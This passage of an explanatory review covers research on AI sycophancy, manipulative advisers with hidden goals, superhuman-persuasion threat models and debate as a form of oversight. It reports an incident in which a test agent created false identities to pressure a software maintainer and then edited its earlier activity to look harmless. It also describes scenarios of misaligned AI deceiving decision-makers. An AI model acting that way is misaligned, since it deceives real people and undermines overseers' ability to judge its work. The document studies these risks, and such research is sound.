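| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more than the AI about what had happened. Even so, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation. It was about 25% of the non-sycophantic group's average rating, which implies averages of roughly 4.2 for that group and 5.2 for the sycophantic group.

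Participants in both experiments also rated the sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Differences in personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the results, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to unusually gullible people.

One possible reason is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider how that person saw things. For example, it might tell the woman whose friend forgot her birthday that her disappointment makes sense, which is true, without asking whether the friend had been ill.

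Cheng and colleagues measured what the AI said, what people believed and what they intended to do, but not whether anyone later apologised. Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiments can't separate the harm done by the sycophantic version from the good done by the critical one. Perhaps the sycophantic AI left people about as stubborn as they had been, and the critical one made them more willing to apologise. A third group that talked to a friend, or to nobody, would help settle this. The comparison with human advice covers only what the advisers said, not how people responded.

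It is also unclear how often participants had been in the wrong in their own conflicts, since the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones and no outsider judged them. For some participants, hearing that they were right may have been good advice.

The result still matters for anyone who uses an AI to check their own decisions. A safety reviewer might tell a model that she is inclined to approve a release and ask if she has missed anything. If the model agrees with whatever she has decided, she learns nothing about the release from its agreement, but she may become more confident and think better of the model. Nobody has run this experiment with reviewers, and professional habits may protect them to some extent.

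### Writing and decision assistants

An assistant can change what people say without first changing what they think. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and the opinions in their texts shifted. According to the paper's title, *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, the writers' own views changed too. Other researchers have found that texts written with AI help become more alike, which might mean that the writers' own views come through less clearly.

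An AI assistant can affect a decision by changing what someone writes, even if it doesn't change what they believe. Suppose a reviewer has serious doubts about a model and asks an assistant to write up her notes. The draft says "some remaining concerns", and she signs it because she is busy and the phrase isn't exactly wrong. The people deciding whether to release the model then read the assistant's judgement under her name. Asking the reviewer about her beliefs wouldn't reveal the assistant's influence, because her opinion hasn't changed.

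In 2025, two teams, Luettgau and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, ran randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper reports that people readily follow AI's personal advice. Neither team found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, so people's willingness to follow the advice is poor evidence that it helps them.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

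Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments tested what happens when someone gives an adviser a goal that its users don't know about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. They covered three subjects:

- **Policy:** people learned about a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition in public.
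- **Finance:** people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They believed they were testing an investment platform.
- **Health:** people chose between two food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. They believed they were testing a health platform.

The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. At the start, each participant gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version with the same kind of goal, but with instructions not to deceive anyone instead of instructions to manipulate. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

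Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also donate money from a small bonus to a campaign, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement.

The published counts give these percentages:

| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed sides** (of those who began on the other side) | | | |
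| Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| **Put up money** (of everyone) | | | |
| Policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. In the finance study, 327 people changed sides after talking to the version told to manipulate, and 175 did not. For the cards, the numbers were 153 and 282:

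odds ratio = (327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.4

The proportion of people who changed sides was 65% instead of 35%, so they were a little under twice as likely to do so, not 3.4 times as likely.

On finance, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, and on policy it changed somewhat more. On health, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards. The other version did no better than the cards at getting people to change sides, and did worse at strengthening a preference they already had. Participants found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards also looked like reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards.

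The effects on choices were smaller. In the policy study, the version told to manipulate raised the proportion of people who changed sides by 18 percentage points compared with the cards, but it raised donations by less than 3 points, which could have been due to chance. It did get more people to sign a petition, 40% compared with 34%. In the health study, neither version clearly changed what people did. The AI clearly got more people to put up money only in the finance study.

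In the finance study, participants invested the bonus in whichever mix of funds they had finally chosen, even if the AI had argued for a different one. Some may therefore have invested because talking about the funds made them more confident, rather than because they were following the AI's advice.

A person can also "change sides" by moving very little, such as from 49 to 51, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't count as having changed sides.

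These experiments measured how much more a conversation with the AI influences people than a set of one-sided cards does. They didn't measure the AI's total influence, because the cards probably changed some minds too. They also had no human advisers, and a financial adviser with the same hidden goal might have done as well as Gemini or better.

In the policy and health studies, people in India were more likely than people in the UK or US to sign, donate, ask for advice or spend their bonus, although their existing views strengthened less often. A company that measured only beliefs would therefore have misjudged how readily they would act. The comparison combined people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so it doesn't show that people in India are easier for an AI to influence.

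### Whether manipulative tactics worked

For the policy conversations only, the researchers also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and blaming or maligning another group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version with only a hidden goal, even though that version's instructions ruled out deception.

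The first version used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies, but it wasn't significantly better at changing beliefs or getting people to act on policy. A monitor that counted suspicious tactics would have rated it far more dangerous, even though its measured effect on people was about the same.

Manipulative instructions may sometimes help. The version told to manipulate did better at strengthening existing preferences on finance and at changing people's minds on health. But the other version was told not to invent information, so it may have done worse because it had to be more careful about facts, rather than because it used less guilt or fear. Those studies didn't count the tactics used, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

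People were more likely to move towards Gemini's position when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. The researchers corrected this part of the analysis after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

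The counts are uncertain because another language model labelled the tactics. Its labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. Experts and ordinary raters also disagreed about many of the difficult examples, as one would expect when the definition of manipulation is disputed.

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated users, including some conversations in which its only instruction was to help the user decide. A labelling model flagged manipulative tactics in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% when Gemini had a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's and 64.5% when the researchers told it to manipulate. The eight tactics didn't include sycophantic agreement, so an adviser could flatter every user without being counted as manipulative.

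### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

An AI agent can also try to influence people while doing another task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were testing agents on a cybersecurity exercise in late July when one agent tried to get harmful code into a real, public software project.

A maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looks after a software project, has to approve each change to it. An AI agent created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

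Nobody had told the agent to deceive or persuade anyone. AISI thinks it did so because this looked like a way to complete the exercise. In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The conditions made this more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to break its limits to finish the exercise, though agents also broke them in runs without this mistake. AISI is still unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the deception is weaker evidence of how it would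 treat people it knew to be real, but the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way.

This case is close to the one that matters for superalignment, because the maintainer, like an overseer, had to decide whether to accept an AI system's work, and the system tried to influence that decision. The model's behaviour was alarming, but the maintainer didn't accept the work. A single refusal doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed, and there was no human attacker to compare the agent with. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

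The maintainer also had an advantage that a company's own reviewers may lack. The request came from strangers, and people who run public software projects have reason to distrust strangers' code. A reviewer who has worked with the same system for a year and found it helpful almost every day would have less reason to suspect it.

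## Whether measured persuasion points to superhuman influence

The agent that pressed a software maintainer in July 2026 failed to get its code accepted. Some researchers fear that a much more capable system would succeed nearly every time. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system can move people far more than any human can.
2. It reaches the people whose decisions matter.
3. It has a reason to influence them.
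4. Nobody notices and corrects the influence in time.

If all four premises are true, people might willingly release or obey a system that they would otherwise have rejected. The persuasion experiments mostly test the premise about ability. Training that rewards approval can give a system a motive to manipulate people, and so can an ordinary task, as when the agent deceived people to finish an exercise. There is much less evidence about access and correction.

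### How the argument developed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have. Such a system could persuade its operators to let it out of a sealed computer, or a government to adopt a policy. Bostrom was reasoning about a hypothetical machine and had no measurements to extrapolate from.

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game in which a confined AI tries to talk its way out. He played the AI, and another person played the gatekeeper. They typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper won by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won his first two games and, by his own account, one of three later games with more money at stake. His wins suggest that some people who are sure they can't be talked into something are wrong. But the persuader was human, and nobody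 else can examine what he said because he kept the transcripts private.

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually. He thought gradual improvement could still do harm, because a society that reasons worse is also worse at noticing problems with AI.

A year later Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described three kinds of persuader precisely enough to test. Each would have to work on about half of the people who tried it:

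| Persuader | What it achieves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People know that it may be lying, talk to it for as long as they like, and then trust it above other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it affects people's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | People prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

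The last column gives Barnes's probability that, with about $100 million of extra effort, the persuader would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called these "very made-up numbers". She considered persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, about a tenth as serious as the usual alignment failures.

Barnes also argued that evolution shouldn't have left many easy ways to control people, because our ancestors probably gained a lot from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. She concluded that a short conversation with an untrusted stranger is unlikely to change what someone does about anything important. Friends and partners, who spend much more time with someone, have far more influence. A human persuader can give that much time to only a few people, but an AI system can give it to many.

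In 2023, Burtell and Woodside warned that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. That October, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If Altman is right about the order, AI could influence the people working on controlling superintelligence before they have finished.

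Recent forum posts have moved away from the idea of an AI with irresistible arguments. In one scenario, a likeable AI that is only slightly superhuman at persuasion gathers a few talented followers and gets them to work together on its behalf. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes an AI that advises a politician. It has been right many times, including about an infrastructure bill that she was wrong to ignore. It then falsely tells her that a longtime human adviser is undermining her. Over a month, she hears the same claim from a colleague and reads it in a think tank report, but both relied on the AI. She never tries to check the claim, because it reaches her in the same way as all the AI's good advice.

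In this version, the AI only has to get people to accept something surprising but plausible, which is much easier than making them believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The argument therefore assumes a less capable AI than Bostrom's version did, but one with a great deal of access and trust.

### Mass opinion, decision-makers and auditors

An AI system could try to influence the public, a few powerful people, or the people who audit it. The argument is different in each case, and the existing evidence fits some cases better than others:

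| Target | What the AI has to do | Closest evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass opinion | Move millions of people a little | Conversations about British policy and about elections in three countries | Researchers paid the participants to pay attention |
| A few decision-makers | Win the trust of particular people or their staff | Google DeepMind's advisers with hidden goals | Participants had one conversation, with little at stake |
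| Auditors of the system | Get a wrong verdict accepted | Evaluators who accepted wrong answers after RLHF; the maintainer who refused an agent's code | The evaluators weren't professional auditors, and the agent was a stranger to the maintainer |

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger to auditors in the introduction to their 2026 study, but they measured the average opinion of ordinary people about national policy. This most resembles measuring the effect of a political campaign, so their result is better evidence about campaigns than about whether an engineer would approve an unsafe model.

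The targets also differ in how much influence the AI needs. A campaign can benefit from shifting everyone's opinion by one point, but the same shift in an auditor's opinion usually achieves nothing, because she either approves the system or doesn't. But the AI may need to persuade only that one person.

### How far ahead of people AI is

The ability premise has good support if it means only that AI is more persuasive than people in typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in their first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had practised against the AI, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 points.

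The AI's effect was therefore about 40% larger than the best person's. That is a clear lead, but far from the power to get almost anyone to do almost anything. Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, doubts that such power is possible. According to Huxiu, he thinks that because people have studied persuasion for thousands of years, they may already be closer to the upper limit of persuasiveness than to the lower one.

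Nobody knows how persuasive AI could become, and the experiments can't show it. The trend with model size gives Willer some support. If that trend held, doubling a 13.9-point effect through size alone would take about 500 million times more computing power. But training and instructions have mattered more than size, and developers could train for persuasion much more intensively than researchers have so far. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with a model, whereas the British researchers who trained a model to pick persuasive replies used about 56,000.

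The evolutionary argument is also limited, because it suggests that people have defences only against the kinds of persuader their ancestors met. None of those could answer in under a second with nearly 300 words of relevant claims, as the AI did in these experiments. People may resist flattery and threats from strangers and still be easily swayed by a large number of claims.

Even so, the persuasive advantage measured so far is far short of the superhuman influence people fear. The experiments make it plausible that future systems will win more arguments, but no participant was talked into a serious act against their firm judgement.

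### What happened in real campaigns

If AI is already more persuasive than the most persuasive people, political campaigns should be benefiting from it. Tadepalli looked for signs of this after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none.

He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

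This is weak evidence about conversational AI. Viewers can't question an advertisement, and it can't fit the dozens of claims that seemed to matter in the experiments. Polls also miss by several points for many reasons, so an effect of half a point could easily be hidden in the result. The midterm results are evidence against a huge effect of AI advertising, but they don't rule out a small one.

Text messages match the experiments more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose chatbot texted voters and identified itself as a chatbot at the start. About 400 of the 23,000 texts (1.7%) led to a conversation. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for Democrats, had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%).

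Tadepalli says that 10% to 20% of the people who replied to one campaign kept talking for an hour or more. CBS News attributes that figure to Vector's Marty Santalucia, who has an interest in the product and was describing people who reply in general, not those in one campaign. If it is right, a few thousand of Vector's 35,000 conversations lasted far longer than those in the experiments. The chatbots clearly have trouble starting conversations but may not have much trouble sustaining them. These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

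Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make them look popular. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones, and these used models that are now old.

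He concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown a large effect outside experiments. None of his cases compares similar voters who did and didn't talk to a chatbot, so there could be a moderate effect that nobody has measured. But he is right that a technology as powerful as some people fear should have left clearer traces after a national election in which both parties could use it.

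### Attention and settled opinions

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have agreed to read long messages, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Canvassers, by contrast, have to deal with people who want them to leave.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that the experiments show real persuasion, but thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. David Rand, a senior author on the election experiments in three countries, also says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, a requirement AIhub describes as a high bar.

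The evidence for Simon's point about existing views is mixed. The election experiments fit it, since they moved opinions less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Many of these people may have opposed the policy only mildly, and someone who has argued against it for twenty years may be much harder to persuade.

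Huxiu reports Brendan Nyhan's view that each new communication technology has caused similar fears, many of which turned out to be exaggerated. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it is a limited guide to a technology that can reply to people, which posters, radio and television couldn't do.

### How small a mass effect could be

Of 8,000 people offered a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, only 73 did so. This figure, which appears often in the debate, comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a Yale study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025). Huxiu repeats it from a feature in *Science*.

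In March 2025 the Yale researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot about college tuition for immigrants. The numbers fell quickly:

- 8,253 people saw the advertisement.
- 248 opened the survey.
- 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot.
- 73 wrote at least two.

Of the 8,253, 73 (about 0.9%) had something like a conversation. Most of the others probably scrolled past the advertisement rather than refusing to talk to an AI. An earlier advertisement without payment reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations of at least one message, or about 0.4%.

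The share of people who talk can be combined with the size of the effect and how long it lasts:

population effect = share who talk × immediate effect × share of the effect that remains

With the 13.9-point effect from the British experiments, and a third of the effect left after a month, as in the American election study, the result is:

(73 / 8,253) × 13.9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.04 points

The average opinion of everyone who saw the advertisement would move by about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. This figure is rough because the inputs come from studies that differ in country, topic and model. Using the 36% to 42% that remained in the large British study of 2025 raises the result only to between 0.04 and 0.05.

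The calculation also assumes that people who reply to an advertisement react like people in an experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that the people they reached through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid study participants did, so the true figure may be lower.

The researchers' own estimate is almost the same. In their first experiment, a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. They estimated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 supporters, or 0.04% of those adults. This figure counts people who changed sides, whereas the other result is in points on an opinion scale, but both are small because so few people talk to the chatbot.

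Reach matters more here than skill. If the AI moved each person it talked to by 60 points and the effect never faded, the paid advertisement would still change average opinion by only about 0.5 points. With the ordinary 13.9-point effect and a third of it remaining, other ways of reaching people give these results:

| How the AI reaches people | Share who talk | Change across the population, points |
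|---|---|---|
| Unpaid advertisement | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Advertisement offering $1 | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| Parsi's text messages | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| An assistant used by half the population (hypothetical) | 50% | 2.3 |

A change of 0.04 points could still decide an extremely close election, but a campaign would have to consider whether its money would do more elsewhere. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports nearly the same range from the journal version.

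That comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect the researchers assumed would remain outside the experiment. They assumed 1% for the advertisement, because participants have to watch the video while real viewers may look away, and 100% for the chatbot. But 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for the advertisement, far less than for the chatbot.

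The models in that study, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were about as persuasive as the videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A more persuasive model has a larger effect in each conversation, but people still have to choose to start one.

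### When people already talk to the AI every day

A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, but the company behind a popular assistant already has users, so the limit on access mostly disappears for them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots each week, sometimes to talk about politics.

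Trust could make an assistant more persuasive than a stranger with the same arguments. Barnes expected people to judge an assistant by the answers they could check, then rely on it for those they couldn't. People sensibly choose doctors and mechanics this way, but it works only if the assistant is about as honest on the questions they can't check as on the ones they can. An assistant that is right about recipes and train times could still mislead its user about whether its successor is safe.

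People may also resist an AI less than they would a person, as Tomaino found with everyday questions such as when to exercise. But in the Yale study, a chatbot told some participants it was an AI and others that it was a teacher from Texas, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. The topic was immigration, on which people may already have firm views, so people's reluctance to argue with an AI may matter less on the subjects where influence would be most dangerous.

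*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* answers three objections to the idea that an AI could gain influence as a trusted adviser. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly, but the paper cites US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people are stubborn. The paper argues that they will have a strong incentive to believe an adviser who is usually right, and that those who distrust it will fall behind those who don't. The third is that the truth will win out, which the paper argues is doubtful because the AI may select and summarise what people read, including the arguments against it.

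The post explicitly assumes a bad case, in which the systems are trying hard to deceive people and may cooperate with each other. It therefore shows how a system might influence people if it had the motive, but gives little evidence that one will have it. Rival systems could also expose each other, but according to the post, this would probably help only sometimes, since a user whose two advisers disagree might stop trusting both or pick the one she likes better.

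The reply about assistants does remove the access limit, but to move the public by 2.3 points, an assistant would have to push the same view on a large share of its users, and any tester could see it. If it misled only one user in 10,000, a tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding an example, but misleading so few people would have almost no effect on average opinion.

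Slight bias is harder to detect than open persuasion. An assistant could bias millions of answers by choosing which facts to mention, without saying anything false, and testers would have to compare many answers to notice the pattern. They could still find it, because slight bias has to be widespread to matter. Rare influence can be important only if it is aimed at particular people.

### When the target is one overseer

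A reviewer who decides whether to release a model reads its output as part of her job, so the model doesn't have to draw her into a conversation. The effect on her has to last only until she signs the approval, not for a month. Two of the three factors in the reach calculation therefore become 1, leaving only the immediate effect. Evidence about advertisements, text messages and fading opinions provides very little information about how much a model could influence her.

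Even the immediate effect may be too small to change the reviewer's decision. Suppose she rates her confidence that the model is safe from 0 to 100 and approves it at 80 or above. If the model's arguments raise her confidence by 13.9 points, they change her decision only if she starts between about 66 and 80. The 13.9-point figure measures a shift in opinions about policy, and professional judgements of safety could be easier or harder to move.

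The measured effect is also an average, and a single reviewer could move much further. Huxiu describes a 45-year-old British woman who completely opposed harsher penalties for protesters who block roads. After she talked to Claude, her support rose from 0 to 84.7. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and she had nothing to lose by changing her answer.

Expertise should help people resist AI persuasion, but the experiments give only weak evidence of how much. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Even the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, and the figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect. A specialist may recognise a bad argument at once in her own field but have little advantage when a system's work goes beyond what she knows.

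For this target, the ability premise is stronger than the argument needs. Ordinary fraudsters sometimes get false accounts past professional auditors without being more persuasive than everyone else. They know more about the accounts than the auditors do, they choose what the auditors see, and the auditors have limited time. An AI system under review could have all these advantages and be no more persuasive than a competent lawyer.

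A reviewer's mistake about an AI system can also be harder to correct than a voter's mistake about a politician. A voter hears from the other side and can vote differently next time. When OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, users could see the problem and the company withdrew the model within days. But if a system hides its behaviour, a reviewer's mistake might not become visible until the system has done serious damage. Her risk of making that mistake depends more on how much of the system's work she can check without its help than on how the system compares with champion debaters.

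## How oversight could work when the judge can be persuaded

A judge who can't check an AI system's work without help could ask a second system to attack it. This is the idea behind debate, the best-known proposal for helping a judge who knows less than the systems she judges. Debate leaves the systems persuasive but sets them against each other, in the hope that the one defending the truth has an advantage. Other proposals try to remove the system's reason to influence people, or to make the judge harder to mislead.

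### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI systems and a human judge:

1. Both systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

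The game depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a lying system will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems debate where a human judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so she switches to Alaska. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and she switches back. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that it expects to change her mind. The judge didn't have to know about passports beforehand, but she does have to judge the last claim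 correctly. If the express service really takes six weeks, the first system has to say so, and she needs some way to find out who is right.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The two systems then split that half in the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge has to check only whether it is prime.

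Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove a general result. A judge with limited computing time who checks one system's answer can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those whose answers have a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. For a debate with one statement on each side, the first system wins if

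∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

A perfect debater can find a statement x about the question q that wins the judge's verdict H whatever reply y its opponent gives. The formula includes the judge's verdict but not whether x is true. If some false statement convinces her and no reply can change her mind, a perfect debater will find it.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging test. Two copies of a model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

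The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers made the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and the judge didn't know which. Judges chose the right answer this often:

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In consultancy, the adviser was wrong half the time, so an accuracy of 54% means that AI judges believed a correct adviser only 8 percentage points more often than an incorrect one. For human judges, the gap was 56 points.

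Khan and colleagues then made the systems more persuasive. Each system wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This made the AI judge less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. The result supports Irving and colleagues' assumption, though in a setting that favoured honesty, because a debater couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real and the judge could have understood the text but wasn't given it.

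*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate more widely, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Most of the AI judges were weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information.

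In another version, the systems chose which answer to defend. The judge believed a consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on those verdicts would have reinforced the consultant's mistakes. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Someone who believed everything an honest model told her would be very accurate, but would have no protection if it started to lie. They measure instead how much better a system does by arguing for the truth:

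agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the correct answer when the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability she gives the incorrect answer when the system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. The published results use squared errors instead of logarithms, which simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false). Halving them gives the gap in the judge's belief:

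| Method | What the judge gets | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments from two opposed systems | 68–71 |
| No adviser | The question alone | 62 |
| Propaganda | One argument from one system | 61 |
| Consultancy | One system, which the judge can question | 14–18 |

In this test, propaganda represents ordinary RLHF. Its poor result suggests that a one-sided argument gave the system no more reason to be truthful than the judge's own opinion did. Consultancy did far worse, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead the judge. The test used only 100 school mathematics problems and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini. People may ask better questions than an AI judge, since Khan and colleagues' human judges benefited much more from a consultant than their AI judges did.

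### Debates in front of people

Two newer studies included people who started with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

The other study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants across several versions and covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went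 from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain looks larger than it is because the group started at 41% on a question with two answers, where answering again at random would have raised accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study did much better, perhaps because they could rely on verified quotations.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, however, AI judges given human profiles and beliefs did better than people after a debate, reaching 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

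A debater can also use tricks unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: returning to information from the start of the debate to anchor the judge's opinion, using fallacies, adding jargon, or writing more. The other side's words stayed the same.

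The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each could have been due to chance. The average probably overstates what a random attempt would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way.

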